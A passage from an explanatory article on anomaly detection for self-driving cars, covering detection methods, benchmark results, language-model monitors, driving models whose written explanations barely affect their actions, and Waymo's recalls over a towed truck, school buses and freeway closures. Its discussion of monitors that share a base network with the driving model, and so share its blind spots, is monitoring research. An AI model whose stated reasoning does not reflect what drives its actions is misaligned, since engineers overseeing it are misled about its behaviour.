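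Another approach measures distance in feature space. Features are the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for each pixel. Engineers pass the training images through the network and record, for each class c, the average features μ_c, along with a matrix Σ that describes how much the features normally vary. The anomaly score of a new pixel with features z is its distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation:

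D = min over c of √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)].

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A pixel that differs from the class average by 2 in only the first feature has a distance of 2. If it differs by 2 in only the second feature, its distance is 4, because that feature normally varies less.

This formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, scored only 20 percent on the anomaly track in 2021. Chan and colleagues explain that a change of setting, such as a new road surface, also moves normal pixels away from the training examples. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) reached 95.9 percent on the same track with a more elaborate version of the idea. They take features from networks that learned from huge numbers of unlabelled images, and train a model to estimate how probable those features are for each known class. Another large network then outlines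 whole objects, and the method averages the anomaly score within each outline. This takes 7.7 seconds per image, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 100 metres in that time.

The last method trains the network on artificial outliers. Researchers paste objects from an unrelated collection into road images and teach the network to be undecided about them. They measure indecision by entropy,

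H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K),

which is highest when all classes have equal shares. With four classes the maximum is 1.39, and the bear's entropy is 0.60. In simplified form, training minimises

L = average of −log p(correct class) over ordinary pixels − λ × average of H over pasted pixels,

where λ sets how much the pasted pixels count. A method of this kind achieved the 85.5 percent in 2021.

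The weakness is that the network may learn what pasted objects look like. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that such networks respond to unusual textures and overlook familiar things in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects within Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Adding these images raised average precision from 92.1 to 94.1 percent on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs. The method takes 0.07 seconds per image. It still raised false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains because nothing like them had appeared in training.

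Artificial outliers also work for lidar. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) choose a random patch of road in a scan, raise some of its points into a smooth, irregular bump, and label the bump as an outlier. They don't rely on the unlabelled objects in existing datasets because these are mostly bins, parking meters and lamps, and the network would learn to detect those in particular.

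### Better scores on old tests, weaker ones on new tests

Average precision on the established camera tests has risen sharply since 2021.

| Test | Top-class probability, 2021 | Best method in 2021 | Best recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 28.0% | 85.5% | 96.6% (Mu and colleagues) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 15.7% | 85.1% | 95.5% (Delić and colleagues) |
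| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found images | 5.6% | 64.9% | 93.6% (PixOOD) |

No method scores best on every test. PixOOD leads on the Fishyscapes images but scores only 68.9 percent on the anomaly track. The method that Mu and colleagues developed scores lower on the Fishyscapes images, at 77.8 percent. They attribute this to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which is a poor guide to very small, isolated objects.

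Delić and colleagues also tested several methods on ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025. One of them, UNO, has an average precision of 96.3 percent on the anomaly track, and it wrongly flags 2 percent of normal pixels when set to detect 95 percent of anomalous ones. On ISSU's still images, after training on Cityscapes, its average precision was 55.5 percent, and it wrongly flagged 93 percent of normal pixels at the same detection rate. Part of the difficulty is the unfamiliar setting, since the average precision of another method, RbA, rose from 56.4 to 79.1 percent when it trained on ISSU's own images.

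Scores also fall when the software has to separate one unknown object from another. *OoDIS* (2024) relabelled the images of the older benchmarks to test this, on the grounds that pixel labels alone are not enough for tracking or navigation. On the anomaly-track images, Delić and colleagues reach 95.9 percent for pixels but 17.7 percent for individual objects, the best object score in their comparison.

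Lidar methods started with much lower scores. The best of the five that Nekrasov and colleagues tested on STU in 2025 had an average precision of 5.2 percent. Li and colleagues reached 61.3 percent a year later.

High scores on these tests do not show that a car is safe. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify software for real roads and does not come close to representing every possible anomaly. The older tests also use mostly clear weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces a benchmark with varied weather and more complicated scenes to address this.

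### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A network learns boundaries between its known classes during training. In common types of network, the raw class scores tend to move further apart as an input moves further from the training data. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores is twice the input's distance from the boundary between them. Softmax then gives the leading class 88 percent at a distance of 1 and 99.995 percent at a distance of 5. A very strange input can therefore receive a more confident label than an ordinary one.

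An unknown object may also share features with a known class. In one STU scan, the network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high certainty. Nekrasov and colleagues note that strange objects often appear in familiar surroundings, which makes a network more likely to give them a familiar label. Li and colleagues show an armchair that a network labelled "road". Road points are extremely common in lidar data, and networks trained on such unbalanced data tend to favour common classes.

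Such cases are difficult for any method based on the network's own scores. If the raw score for "other-vehicle" is high, the top-class probability is high and the energy is low, so neither method flags the chair as unknown. A network that confidently repeats one wrong label doesn't even give the sign of trouble that the changing labels gave in Tempe.

### Why most alarms would be false

Unknown objects are rare on real roads, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains an unknown object, and a detector raises an alarm in 95 percent of those scenes and in 1 percent of all others. In a million scenes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

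| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With an unknown object | 100 | 95 |
| Without one | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.9 percent. If b is the share of scenes with an unknown object, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would raise that share to about half.

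The lidar data show the same effect. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses camera images to improve a lidar detector and tests it on the STU validation scans, where 87,499 of 193.9 million points are anomalous. When set to catch 95 percent of those points, the detector also flags 20.55 million normal ones, or about 250 for every anomalous point it catches. The lidar-only method it builds on flags 67.54 million normal points. These are not separate alarms, because one object accounts for many points. But strange objects are far more common in these scans than in ordinary traffic, where the ratio of false to correct flags would probably be higher.

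The camera benchmarks hide much of this problem because every photograph in the anomaly track contains an unknown object, and about 14 percent of all pixels are anomalous. When Mu and colleagues' method detects 95 percent of anomalous pixels, it also flags 2.5 percent of normal ones, so about 86 percent of the pixels it flags are anomalous. If only one image in 10,000 contained an unknown object and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.05 percent of flagged pixels would be anomalous.

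A second check could remove many false alarms. If it kept 95 percent of the real alarms and dismissed 99 percent of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false alarms would remain. This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first detector's. But an oddly shaped shadow that triggers the first may well trigger the second, and may do so again in the next image. Repeating the same check a tenth of a second later therefore adds less new evidence than it seems to. Researchers have begun to test detection over time. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), for example, assembles four video benchmarks.

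### Detecting any solid thing

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Pinggera and colleagues developed a method that uses the two views from a stereo camera to calculate whether a small patch of the image lies flat, like the road, or stands up from it, and reports the patches that stand up. It doesn't need a list of object classes, so it can detect a bear or a lost exhaust pipe as easily as a box. They found that errors in the measured distances can cause false alarms in simpler geometric methods, and proposed adding a neural network that uses appearance. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) then combined such a network with the geometric method.

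A simple method for lidar removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into objects. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, removing the ground is sensitive to the chosen settings and loses many small objects. The gaps between lidar beams also widen with distance. Beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a brick lying on the road may reflect one row of points or none.

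An occupancy map collects such evidence over time. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the odds that each one contains something solid. If a cell starts at even odds and each laser return from it multiplies the odds of occupancy by four, two returns raise them to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. A beam that passes through the cell lowers the odds. The planner keeps the car out of occupied cells, whatever they contain. The map does not by itself predict where an object will move next, so it would have shown that something was on the road in Tempe but not that it was about to enter the car's lane.

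Software can also search camera images for unknown objects by outlining the area that a network recognises as road and looking for holes in it. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a method that treats any hole as a possible obstacle, then uses a vision-language model to dismiss those that match a known class, such as a car. On the Fishyscapes images from Lost and Found, this raised average precision to 67.4 percent, from 17.2 percent for the earlier method it builds on, without any retraining.

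These methods do not need a complete list of classes, so a car that uses them is less likely to drive into something merely because its software cannot name it. The methods still depend on the object's shape or appearance differing enough from the road.

### Why stopping for everything unfamiliar is not safe

Even if a car could detect every unknown object, stopping for all of them would sometimes be wrong, because objects that look alike to an obstacle detector can call for different actions.

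| On the road ahead | What an obstacle detector may find | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty plastic bag | A small object | Drive on, perhaps a little slower |
| Steam from a manhole | A large object that changes shape | Slow down in case it hides something |
| Rock | A small object | Steer around it or stop |
| Floodwater | A flat surface, or nothing | Stop before it and find another route |

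A bag and a rock of the same size may return similar lidar points. Software that treats them the same will either brake hard for bags or hit rocks. Floodwater poses the opposite problem from steam, because it is dangerous but nothing sticks up from the road. The software needs to determine whether an object is soft, heavy, deep or likely to move, but it does not always need to identify the object. *VOLA* (2026) takes this approach, using a vision-language model to predict objects' attributes.

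Hard braking is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 20 metres a second, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both brake equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the first. If the first car slows gently instead, by 2 metres a second each second, the gap shrinks by only about 2 metres before the second driver reacts.

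Whether a detector with many false alarms does more good than harm depends on how the car responds. In the example of a million scenes, suppose half of the 95 real alarms prevent a crash. If hard braking causes a rear-end collision in one of every 1,000 false alarms, the detector prevents about 48 crashes and causes 10. If it does so in one of every 100, the detector causes 100 crashes. Slowing gently would make false alarms less dangerous, but the car might not stop in time for a rock that its sensors detect late.

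## Experiments with familiar objects in misleading settings

A detector of unknown objects looks for things that match no class on the software's list. Stop signs are on nearly every such list, but they can still mislead a car. Tesla cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards, and a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights has caused a Tesla's driver-assistance system to disengage. Amine Elhafsi and colleagues at Stanford University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory based their experiments in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* on these two incidents, which have since become the standard examples of a semantic anomaly. Driverless cars have made similar mistakes in real traffic, for instance with a towed truck.

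### Correct detections and a wrong conclusion

As the Tesla followed the truck, its display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The software correctly identified the objects as traffic lights but treated them as signals for the road. Obeying traffic lights is correct in ordinary traffic, but the software lacked the information that the truck was carrying these lights. Training data rarely include such relationships between objects. For example, BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, does not distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore.

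Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, give a formal definition. A scene is a semantic anomaly if it contains two objects oᵢ and oⱼ for which

R(oᵢ, oⱼ) ∉ C,

where R is the relation between the objects and C is the set of relations that are normal on a road. "Mounted on" is a normal relation between a traffic light and a pole. "Carried on" is not a normal relation between a traffic light and a truck. Nobody can write out C in full, since there are too many pairs of objects and each pair can be related in many ways.

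Detectors of unknown objects do not measure these relations. A realistic stop sign on a billboard looks like the stop signs in the training data, so its top-class probability is high, its energy is low, and its features are close to the class average. All three measures correctly indicate that the sign is familiar.

### A language model that reads a list of objects

Elhafsi and colleagues reasoned that a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing might be able to identify odd relations without being given a list of them. They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a car with one forward camera and a planner with fixed rules for stop signs and traffic lights. In 20 episodes, the car encountered only real stop signs or working lights. Another 16 had a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or poster, 18 had a truck carrying a traffic light, and 15 had something strange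 in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat.

Twice a second, an object detector that accepts text descriptions as classes listed the objects in the camera image and their settings. A program inserted this list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model that processes only text. The prompt showed the model how to work through four questions about each object: whether it is common, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it can cause an unsafe manoeuvre. One example in the prompt was a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light. The model then classified the scene as normal or anomalous.

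For comparison, the researchers ran two conventional detectors on the same scenes. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other, SCOD, estimated the uncertainty in an object detector's output.

| Monitor | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic light on truck | Strange object | All anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |
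| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |
| Language model with exact object lists | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

The Mahalanobis distance is the fairest comparison for the language model because it had almost the same false-alarm rate. It found about half as many anomalies. SCOD did fairly well only on the trucks, partly because the simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's perception software often failed to detect. Many of those scenes therefore also contained an ordinary perception error.

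The scoring makes every monitor look better than it is, because one alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection, but false alarms were counted at every half-second check. A false-alarm rate of 22 percent therefore means one false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average.

For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the object detector's list with the simulator's description of the scene, which is privileged data, meaning information a real car would not have. Most of the errors disappeared, so most had come from the list and not from the language model's reasoning. For example, the detector had reported signs "on a billboard" where there was no billboard. But even with a perfect list, the monitor raised a false alarm about every six seconds. The planner also got the positions of ordinary stop signs and traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the experiment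 provides little evidence about a car that is also making ordinary perception mistakes.

Some errors came from the language model. It flagged a roadside building because the building could block the car's view. It classified one stop sign on a billboard as normal because an autonomous vehicle should be able to obey stop signs. In both cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the answer. The model's explanations also often copied the examples in the prompt.

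The language model could not replace conventional detectors either. It caught 9 percent of the mistakes made by the car's object detector, with a false-alarm rate of 42 percent, while SCOD caught 80 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 46 percent. Each method therefore catches errors that the other misses, as diverse redundancy requires, but a car that used both would have to handle both sets of false alarms.

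A second experiment tested whether an odd scene predicts failure. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls with a distracting object nearby, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The language model flagged 86 percent of the 250 episodes. The arm failed in 52 percent of the flagged episodes and 68 percent of the others, so a flag did not predict failure. The model flagged scenes that would confuse a person, but the arm often failed for reasons nobody could identify.

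### Comparing a scene with earlier drives

A language model takes time to produce words, and a list of objects loses much of what is in an image. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, worked directly on the image instead. They used DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images, to convert each of 256 small patches of a camera image into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents what the patch looks like. They did the same for images from normal drives and stored the results. For a new patch with embedding e, the anomaly score is

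s = −max over n of (e · n) / (|e| |n|),

where n runs through the stored embeddings. The score is lowest, at −1, when a stored patch points in exactly the same direction. A second version first outlines whole objects and averages the embeddings within each outline.

The researchers tested both versions and GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model, on CARLA scenes of the same kinds. The table shows the share of anomalous frames that each method flagged.

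| Method | Traffic light on truck | Stop sign on billboard | Strange object | All anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 12% | 62% | 33% | 3% |
| Whole-object embeddings, with small detections removed | 54% | 17% | 37% | 44% | 17% |

GPT-4o usually recognised an elephant or a robot on the road but classified most of the subtler scenes as normal. Ronecker and colleagues suggest that the prompt contained too few examples to make clear what counts as a semantic anomaly, and that the simulator's artificial look may also have contributed.

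These figures look far worse than the 92 percent in the earlier study, mainly because they count single frames rather than whole encounters. If a monitor flags 12 percent of frames and its errors are independent from frame to frame, it has a 72 percent chance of raising at least one alarm in ten frames. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the real chance is probably lower.

The embeddings mostly responded to things that looked new. In one scene, the patch-based version flagged the Cybertruck, which was absent from the stored drives, but not the traffic light on it. This happens because it compares each patch separately. Patches of a stop sign and a billboard both get low scores because each matches a stored example, even if no stored image shows the two together.

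### Real scenes

Simulated billboards may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) collected 12 real scenes publicly documented as having confused automated vehicles. The scenes included a car covered with a picture of cyclists, lines of road salt that look like lane markings, flags that a car misclassified as traffic lights, and a police officer directing traffic by hand. An object detector generated a text description of each scene, and four language models evaluated the descriptions.

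The models often gave different results. Their confidence that the scene was anomalous was 95, 90, 45 and 14 percent for a truck with printed stop signs on the back, and 85, 82, 10 and 5 percent for the police officer.

Even the high scores are weak evidence, because the researchers had given the object detector a description of every anomaly in advance, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". Describing how the objects relate is the hard part, and a car meeting a new combination would have no such description. The test also contained no normal scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have got a perfect score.

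Brusnicki and colleagues ran a more demanding test on real road photographs, half of them normal. They asked 32 vision-language models whether each scene was anomalous, yes or no. GPT-5 found 77 percent of the anomalies and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 70 percent. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash's detection rate rose from 62 to 90 percent when the researchers asked it to describe the street, the signs and signals, the movable objects and the weather separately before judging the scene.

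The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on several thousand labelled photographs. Gemini drafted the labels, and two people reviewed and corrected them. Training raised the model's detection rate from 48 to 90.8 percent and its accuracy from 55 to 93.8 percent. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on kinds of anomaly that the collection lacks.

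The figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. At that rate, nearly all alarms on real roads would be false, because anomalies are far rarer there than in this test.

Video makes the task harder. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose a vision-language model that checks the road once or twice a second, separately from the main driving software, and hands control to a fallback system if it finds a serious anomaly. They tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 on clips from practice material for the British driving test. It found 51 of 66 hazards, but also raised an alarm in 84 of 180 normal stretches of video, so only 38 percent of its alarms were for real hazards. The researchers' target is at least 80 percent. They count it as met because the model reached 83 percent on a set of road photographs, most of which showed damage.

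The most useful finding concerns compression, in which engineers store a large model's internal values with fewer digits so that it fits on a car's computer. One compressed version of Cosmos-Reason1 had given the best results on photographs, but on video it found only 7 of the 66 hazards. It still returned answers at the normal speed, so nothing in its operation would have revealed the problem.

### Judging the action instead of the scene

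A car that recognises an anomaly must still choose the right action. If a monitor correctly flags a stop sign on a billboard and the fallback is to stop, the car still stops for the billboard. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether the car's action suits the scene. The normal action is to drive past the billboard but to stop for a water-filled fire hose across the lane, and doing the opposite in either case is an anomaly.

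The monitor gives a vision-language model a short video clip that ends before the decisive moment, and the model predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. The model then receives a description of what the car did and compares it with the prediction by a fixed rule. In one example, the model identified a stop sign as a picture on a billboard and predicted that the car should continue. The car had braked from 45 miles an hour to a stop, so the monitor reported an anomaly.

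This method classified 83.0 percent of 235 video clips correctly, compared with 74.5 percent when the same model judged the whole clip in one step. It found 77 percent of the wrong actions instead of 54 percent, but false alarms rose from 7 to 12 percent. The comparison step was almost never wrong, and nearly all the errors arose when the model predicted what the scene required.

In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. The model's prompt included an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures, which may help more with billboards than with fire hoses.

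The evidence is preliminary. An AI video generator produced all the clips, and the researchers chose the prompt from more than 30 wordings by comparing results on the same 235 clips. The fixed rule treats "continue" and "slow" as equivalent, so the monitor cannot report a car that slows down for no reason. The monitor compares the scene with what the car has already done, so it would need the planner's intended path to prevent a mistake.

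### Driving models that reason in words

Another approach is to build the reasoning into the driving software. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and produces a path for the car. Some of these models first write a short explanation, such as "Slow down because a worker is stepping into the lane."

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of the best-known models that explain their decisions as well as plan a path. NVIDIA trained the model on driving scenes labelled with the causes of each decision. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the model's explanations and make them match its planned path. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately than one that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. NVIDIA's tests of its own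 model suggest that reasoning helps in hard traffic, but difficult cases are a much broader group than misleading billboards.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a far simpler model than NVIDIA's. It uses only a front camera, writes no explanations and has 68 million adjustable values, a small fraction of the number in NVIDIA's models. After less than a day of training, it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator, though its training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim scenes, which may have helped. The result shows that a model can drive well in general without reasoning in words, but the benchmark does not isolate rare scenes, where explanations should matter most.

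Two studies also cast doubt on whether the explanations affect the driving at all. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning barely changed the planned path, while removing information about the car's own motion and route changed it a great deal. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that removing the explanation left the paths of two driving models nearly unchanged, and calls the reasoning "functionally decorative".

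*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the connection between a model's explanation and its driving varies between models. The researchers edited the explanations of four models and removed objects from the images. For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence or wording of the explanation affected the path more than its meaning did. When an object was removed, a model could correctly revise its explanation but still not drive accordingly.

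A model might therefore write that the stop sign is only a picture and brake anyway. It might also drive correctly for a reason unrelated to its explanation, which would mislead engineers assessing whether it can handle other billboards. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning made explanations and actions 37 percent more consistent. But the two can agree without one causing the other, since the model derives both from the same images. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the training explanations from the internal record of a rule-based planner, so that they at least describe what determined the path in the training examples.

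Driving models may depend on camera images less than one would expect. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, damaged the camera input of one driving model in several ways, such as by replacing it with noise or scrambling the positions of its parts. Some kinds of damage barely changed the driving, while others greatly affected safety. A model that relies heavily on its own recent speed and direction can score well in ordinary traffic while making little use of the images, but it would be badly prepared for a scene whose meaning depends on a visual detail.

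### How much delay is acceptable

The systems differ several hundredfold in speed. The researchers used different hardware, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

| System | Time per decision | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step action monitor (Adejumo and colleagues) | 46.9 s | 650 m |
| GPT-5, one question (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 28.7 s | 400 m |
| Cosmos-Reason1 on video (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.5 s | 7 m |
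| Small model trained for the task (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 0.08 s | 1 m |

Runwal and colleagues argue that half a second is fast enough because semantic anomalies develop over seconds. This is plausible for the standard examples. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes seven seconds to reach a billboard that becomes readable at 100 metres, and a truck carrying traffic lights may stay ahead of the car for minutes. The argument is less plausible when a person steps out from behind an advertisement showing pedestrians.

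Driving models have to be faster because they control the car directly. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), its Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path on a computer designed for cars. It saves time partly by writing an explanation only when one is needed. A stop sign on a billboard looks much like any other stop sign, so this design helps with semantic anomalies only if the model can detect that an ordinary-looking scene needs an explanation.

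### Monitors and drivers trained on the same data

In the simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, the anomalies made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway. The language model's 8 percent miss rate was therefore measured on scenes in which the main system had failed, and this is the rate needed to judge a backup. But the main system was a simple planner with a few fixed rules and had almost nothing in common with the language model that monitored it.

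Newer driving models and monitors have much more in common. NVIDIA built Cosmos-Reason1, the monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested, by training Qwen2.5-VL further on robotics data. *Alpamayo-R1* uses a Cosmos-Reason model as the core of its driving software. The driving model that He and colleagues examined and the small monitor that Brusnicki and colleagues trained are also built on Qwen2.5-VL. A carmaker could easily pair a driving model with a monitor that started as the same network, trained on the same images and text.

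If a driving model and its monitor are built from the same network, and that network never learned that a filled fire hose is an obstacle, the driving model may drive over the hose and the monitor may approve. Later training could correct this in one of them, but that isn't guaranteed. To check, a developer would have to run both on the same rare scenes and count how often the monitor misses the driving model's mistakes.

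## Waymo's recalls, 2023 to 2026: a towed truck, school buses and closed freeway lanes

Cars that run the same software share its flaws, and a driving model and a monitor built from one network may also share flaws. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a rider, no one was injured, and the damage was minor.

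Waymo responded with new software and then a recall. In the United States, owners usually have to bring in a recalled car for repair. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so its recalls mainly inform the public and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, often after the repair is complete. For each recall, Waymo must file a report describing the defect. These reports are the most direct account of what the cars did, but they are short, and Waymo writes them itself.

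### Two collisions with one towed truck

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup it was towing stuck out into the travel lane on the right. The first Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side at a low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and the second car came upon the pickup in much the same position.

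A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it. This pickup faced backwards with its front wheels turned sharply, so it travelled at a constant slant, to one side of the tow truck's path. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

Waymo has not published the path that its software predicted, but a simple model shows how a slanted vehicle can mislead a prediction. Most vehicles go roughly where they point, so their orientation is good evidence of where they are heading. If a vehicle moves at speed v and its body points at an angle θ to the road, a model that relies on orientation alone predicts that after t seconds it will have moved sideways by

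v × t × sin θ.

At 10 metres a second and an angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle would move 2.6 metres sideways in one second and 5.2 metres in two, which is more than the width of a lane. The pickup actually kept moving straight ahead. A car that expected it to swing out of the lane would have had no reason to brake. The damage to the car's front left side is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

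Trailers also sit at an angle to the vehicle towing them on a bend, but they straighten out within seconds, whereas the pickup stayed at an angle. The scene is a real counterpart to the simulated truck carrying traffic lights, because only the relation between the two vehicles was odd. Waymo's software may also have given the pickup's orientation more weight than its observed movement, as Uber's software gave Herzberg's label more weight than her observed movement.

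### Why the second car gave no independent check

Waymo reported that all 444 cars covered by the recall had the defect, so once one of them had hit the pickup, another that approached it from the same direction was likely to hit it too. Human drivers have different habits and pay attention to different things. If one in 1,000 would misjudge a truck like this, the next driver's chance of hitting it would still be about one in 1,000 after another driver had hit it.

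The shared software was therefore a common cause of errors across the whole fleet. Errors caused by shared software occur wherever the difficult scene is, in as many cars as pass through it. A fleet operator may expect errors to be scattered across cars and days instead, even though the second car was not designed as a backup for the first. A shared fallback can also concentrate errors in this way, as a power cut in San Francisco showed in December 2025.

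Shared software also lets Waymo correct a whole fleet faster than human drivers could all learn the same lesson. Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and every affected car had it by 12 January. But the second car hit the pickup within minutes of the first, too soon for a software update to prevent the collision.

### School buses: a correct stop that ended too early

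American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to two features that conflicted. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This feature had caused no known problem of this kind until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus, but the software would then determine that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,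 and the car would drive on to clear the way.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and continued before its stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. The company filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

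Waymo added that the cars' sensors remained fully able to detect people while the cars passed a bus. That is a safeguard, but passing a stopped bus still removes the safety margin that the law provides. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district described a Waymo car that passed a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

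### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. The NTSB is investigating one such incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with earlier ones. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the defect. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that, according to NHTSA, most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete.

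That majority is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and about 50 weeks passed between then and the query. If the weekly number of passings had stayed the same, about 85 percent would have come after the fix. Even if the fix had prevented four-fifths of them, slightly more than half of the total would have come after it. These estimates are rough because they ignore school holidays and the number of cars on the road.

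Press accounts also disagree about the period in which the violations occurred. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district counted 19 violations after the update. Good Morning America reports that school officials had counted at least 19 since the school year began in August, which would include the weeks before the update. The second account is more specific about the starting date, so 19 is not a reliable measure of how often the repaired software failed.

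The remaining violations may not all have the same cause. Wilson describes one in which a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, misidentified a school bus. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented that. Waymo responds that it has received no citations for school-bus violations since March 2026. This is encouraging, though a citation requires someone to record the car passing the bus and act on it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

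### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to riders around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. Its cars' failures around freeway construction then became the clearest example of a problem that returned after attempts to fix it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars enter planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
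| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to issue a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates its cars and resumes freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
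| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

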